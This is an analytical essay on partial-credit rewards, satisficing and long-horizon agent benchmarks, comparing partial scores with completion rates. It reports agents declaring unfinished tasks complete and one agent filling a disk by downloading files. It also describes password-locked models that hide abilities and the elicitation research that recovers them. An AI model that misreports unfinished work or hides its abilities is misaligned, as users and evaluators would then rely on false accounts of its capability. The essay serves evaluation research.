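The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for searching through options until one is good enough, instead of searching for the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his alternatives and calculates well enough to always pick the best one. A satisficer needs only an aspiration level, the least they will accept.

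A policy trained with GRPO has no fixed level of this kind. The closest equivalent is the group's average reward, which changes with the policy's own results. If one program in a group passes all ten tests and the rest score 0.8, training reinforces the full solution, whereas a satisficer content with 0.8 would ignore it. A developer could produce satisficing by capping the reward at 0.8. Without a cap, a policy can still get stuck at 0.8, but this isn't satisficing in Simon's sense.

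Agents that decide when to stop come closer to Simon's idea. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Zongxia Li, Zhongzhi Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, with partial credit for subtasks and a 90-minute limit. In 14 runs, the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark of 0.95. On one legal task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left.

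These agents probably hadn't decided that partial work was enough. The final checks were hidden from them, and Zongxia Li and colleagues attribute the early stops to poor verification. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* checks the work each time an agent declares a task complete, and makes the agent continue if the task is incomplete. Of these declarations, 92% came in runs that never passed. Unlike a satisficer, who knows that a better option may exist, these agents presented unfinished work as finished, which is worse for a user who relies on it.

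### When partial work is good enough

The break-even rule also applies to the user's interests, with the value of each result to the user in place of its reward. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, an honest partial result is worth $v$, and a failed attempt at the whole task does damage $d$. The user should want the attempt when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{v+d}{1+d}$$

If a full solution is worth 1, partial work 0.5 and a failed attempt −0.5, attempting the full solution is better than settling for partial work only when the attempt succeeds more than two thirds of the time. A plateau is therefore benign when the training reward for partial work roughly matches its value to the user, but harmful when a program the user can't use at all receives a reward of 0.8.

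Ambitious attempts can do damage. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. One agent detected that its computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Failed attempts can also be expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, computation for GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $664 per unsolved task on average, compared with $101 per solved task.

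But continuing usually didn't destroy earlier work in that benchmark. Of 693 runs, 267 raised their score by more than 0.05 after the first half hour. Only 65, mostly in games and puzzles, ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. The risk of losing partial work is therefore a weak general reason for these agents to stop early.

Partial work may also fall short of what an employer would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

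### What a rising average can hide

The argument that a plateau limits capability is more about later training than present usefulness. Suppose partial credit raises the average score from 0.4 to 0.8, while full solutions fall from one attempt in 1,000 to one in 100,000. With 768 rollouts per step, the earlier policy produces a full solution about every 1.3 steps and the later one about every 130. Switching to outcome-only reward could still work, because a softmax policy gives every output a nonzero probability. But each success would take about a hundred times as long to appear, so the policy with the higher average would be a much worse starting point.

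On DELTA's HAS problems, full solutions became common after the reward was changed, so a plateau need not be permanent. This doesn't test the ceiling argument, however, because the starting model had no measurable successes for partial credit to remove. The same is true of PREPEND, where no full solutions appeared. REGEX is a better test because the model started with a few successes. The warm-up still made later training faster, so a short period of partial credit evidently didn't remove the successes that training needed.

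The small losses in pass@16 under pass-rate reward suggest the opposite. In three of the four comparisons by Li and colleagues, pass-rate reward did steadily worse relative to outcome-only reward as the number of attempts increased. For their main model with GRPO, it was 0.3 points ahead with one attempt, then 0.6 behind with four, 1.2 with eight and 2.0 with sixteen. This would happen if partial credit had made some rare solutions rarer, but also if outcome-only reward had added more rare solutions. Only a comparison with the untrained model could distinguish the two explanations.

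Outcome-only reward may also narrow a model's abilities. Sun and colleagues describe earlier research in which models trained on verifiable outcomes beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched or beat them with many attempts. None of these results shows partial credit removing an ability that later training couldn't recover. The evidence for a ceiling is therefore mostly theory, plus a loss of about two points that might have another cause.

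### Absent, rarely sampled or trained away

A model that produces no full solutions may never have had the ability, may have it but rarely use it, or may have lost it in training. Sampling from both the starting model and the model at the plateau helps distinguish these cases, as does training briefly on correct examples.

| Ability | Starting model, many samples | Plateau model, many samples | Plateau model on new problems, after training on a few examples |
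|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No full solutions | No full solutions | Little improvement |
| Rarely sampled | A few | A few | Rapid improvement |
| Trained away | Some | Fewer or none | Rapid improvement if much of the skill remains |

Sampling can only put an upper limit on how common full solutions are. Sun and colleagues use 128 failures as their standard, which for a single problem is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If 100 similar problems each produce 128 failures, the upper limit on their average success rate falls to about 0.02%.

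The test with correct examples comes from research on capability elicitation, which tries to find the best a model can do instead of what it does by default. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the abilities were present even when ordinary prompts couldn't bring them out. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the abilities without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow domain.

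Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers. It was less reliable, probably because the model first has to produce a good answer by itself. In an extreme example, Clay and colleagues' model had been trained to avoid the correct answer, and neither outcome-only reward nor step rewards brought it back. A developer who suspects that training has suppressed full solutions should therefore try demonstrations before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

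A password-locked model is an imperfect stand-in for a model at a partial-credit plateau, because the lock keeps the ability intact for prompts with the password, while nothing in partial-credit training preserves an unused method. The demonstrations might also teach a new skill instead of recovering an old one. To check, a developer could give the same examples to a similar model that never had the ability. If the plateau model needs far fewer examples, or improves on kinds of problems that the examples don't cover, some of the skill probably survived.

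Failed elicitation is harder to interpret because the method may have been too weak. Researchers can test the method on a password-locked model, which is a similar model with an ability they have deliberately hidden. If the method recovers that ability, its failure on the plateau model is better evidence that the plateau model lacks the ability being tested.

### Partial scores and finished tasks

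Recent benchmarks show how far partial scores can exceed full completion rates. The figures below for Simular's agent Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 come from the leaderboard site Steel.dev. According to the site, the Fable run used modified tasks and grading. The figures for Claude Mythos 5 on a set of legal tasks come from a Hacker News summary of Anthropic's system card. The last column is calculated from the other two, counting each finished task as 100%.

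| Benchmark and system | Average partial score | Tasks finished | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Grok 4.5 | 51% | 19.6% | 39% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 42.9% | 46% |
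| Legal tasks, Claude Mythos 5 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 90% |

Fable 5.1 finished about twice as many *OSWorld 2.0* tasks as Opus 4.8, but it had a slightly larger gap between its partial score and its completion rate (36 points versus 34). Fable 5.1 and Sai did equally well on the tasks they left unfinished, so nearly all of Fable's lead over Sai in partial score came from finishing more tasks.

A large gap between partial credit and full completion doesn't show that a model has learned to settle for partial work. A model that meets each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 21 requirements of a task only about 17% of the time. That alone could produce the legal result. The *OSWorld 2.0* results don't fit this pattern. The benchmark's tasks average 27 checkpoints, and an agent that passed each one independently 54.8% of the time would almost never finish a task.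 Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

Completion rates also fall as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes, though partial scores stayed high.

The meaning of a partial score also depends on how the benchmark awards credit. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state against every checkpoint, in any order. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lets one requirement depend on another and counts the dependent one as failed if its prerequisite fails. Suppose a task has four requirements, each dependent on the one before, and an agent's final state meets all but the second. It would score 0.75 under *OSWorld 2.0*'s rule, if the checkpoints had equal weight, and 0.25 under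 *WebArena-Pro*'s.

### What an evaluator can infer

A high partial score is easy to mistake for a high completion rate. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called Sai's 73% a "success rate" and inferred that the agent could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help, although it had finished 28% of them. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the same benchmark, a figure Steel.dev identifies as a partial score. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by plotting the completion rate and keeping both scores in the data.

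The partial score alone gives only an upper limit on how many tasks the agent completed. An agent that scores 72.6% can't have finished more than 72.6% of the tasks, but it could have finished none if it missed a few checkpoints in each. The score is better evidence that the agent can do many parts of the work under the test's conditions. The parts it missed aren't necessarily easy and may include the hardest step.

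Partial scores can also rank models differently from completion rates. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial credit, but its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 doesn't clearly support this. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens and scored five points higher on partial credit, but its completion rate was also nearly eight points higher. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of computation, because the two are different models.

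When an evaluator wants to know whether a model *could* complete a dangerous task, a high partial score with few completions is a reason to test more. Kimi K2.6 passed none of the 46 tasks in the test by Zongxia Li and colleagues, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five of them, including 0.94 on one. With more attempts, more time or a few demonstrations, it might have passed some of these.

In that test, the 90-minute limit ended 79% of the unresolved runs while the agent was still working, although most of those runs weren't close to finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of the 46 tasks. It passed 14 of 47 in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which kept those tasks, added one of the same type and allowed three hours. The developers also repaired faulty tasks and made agents continue when they wrongly declared a task complete, so the extra time explains only part of the increase. Training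 on partial credit can't explain any of it, because the model was the same in both tests.
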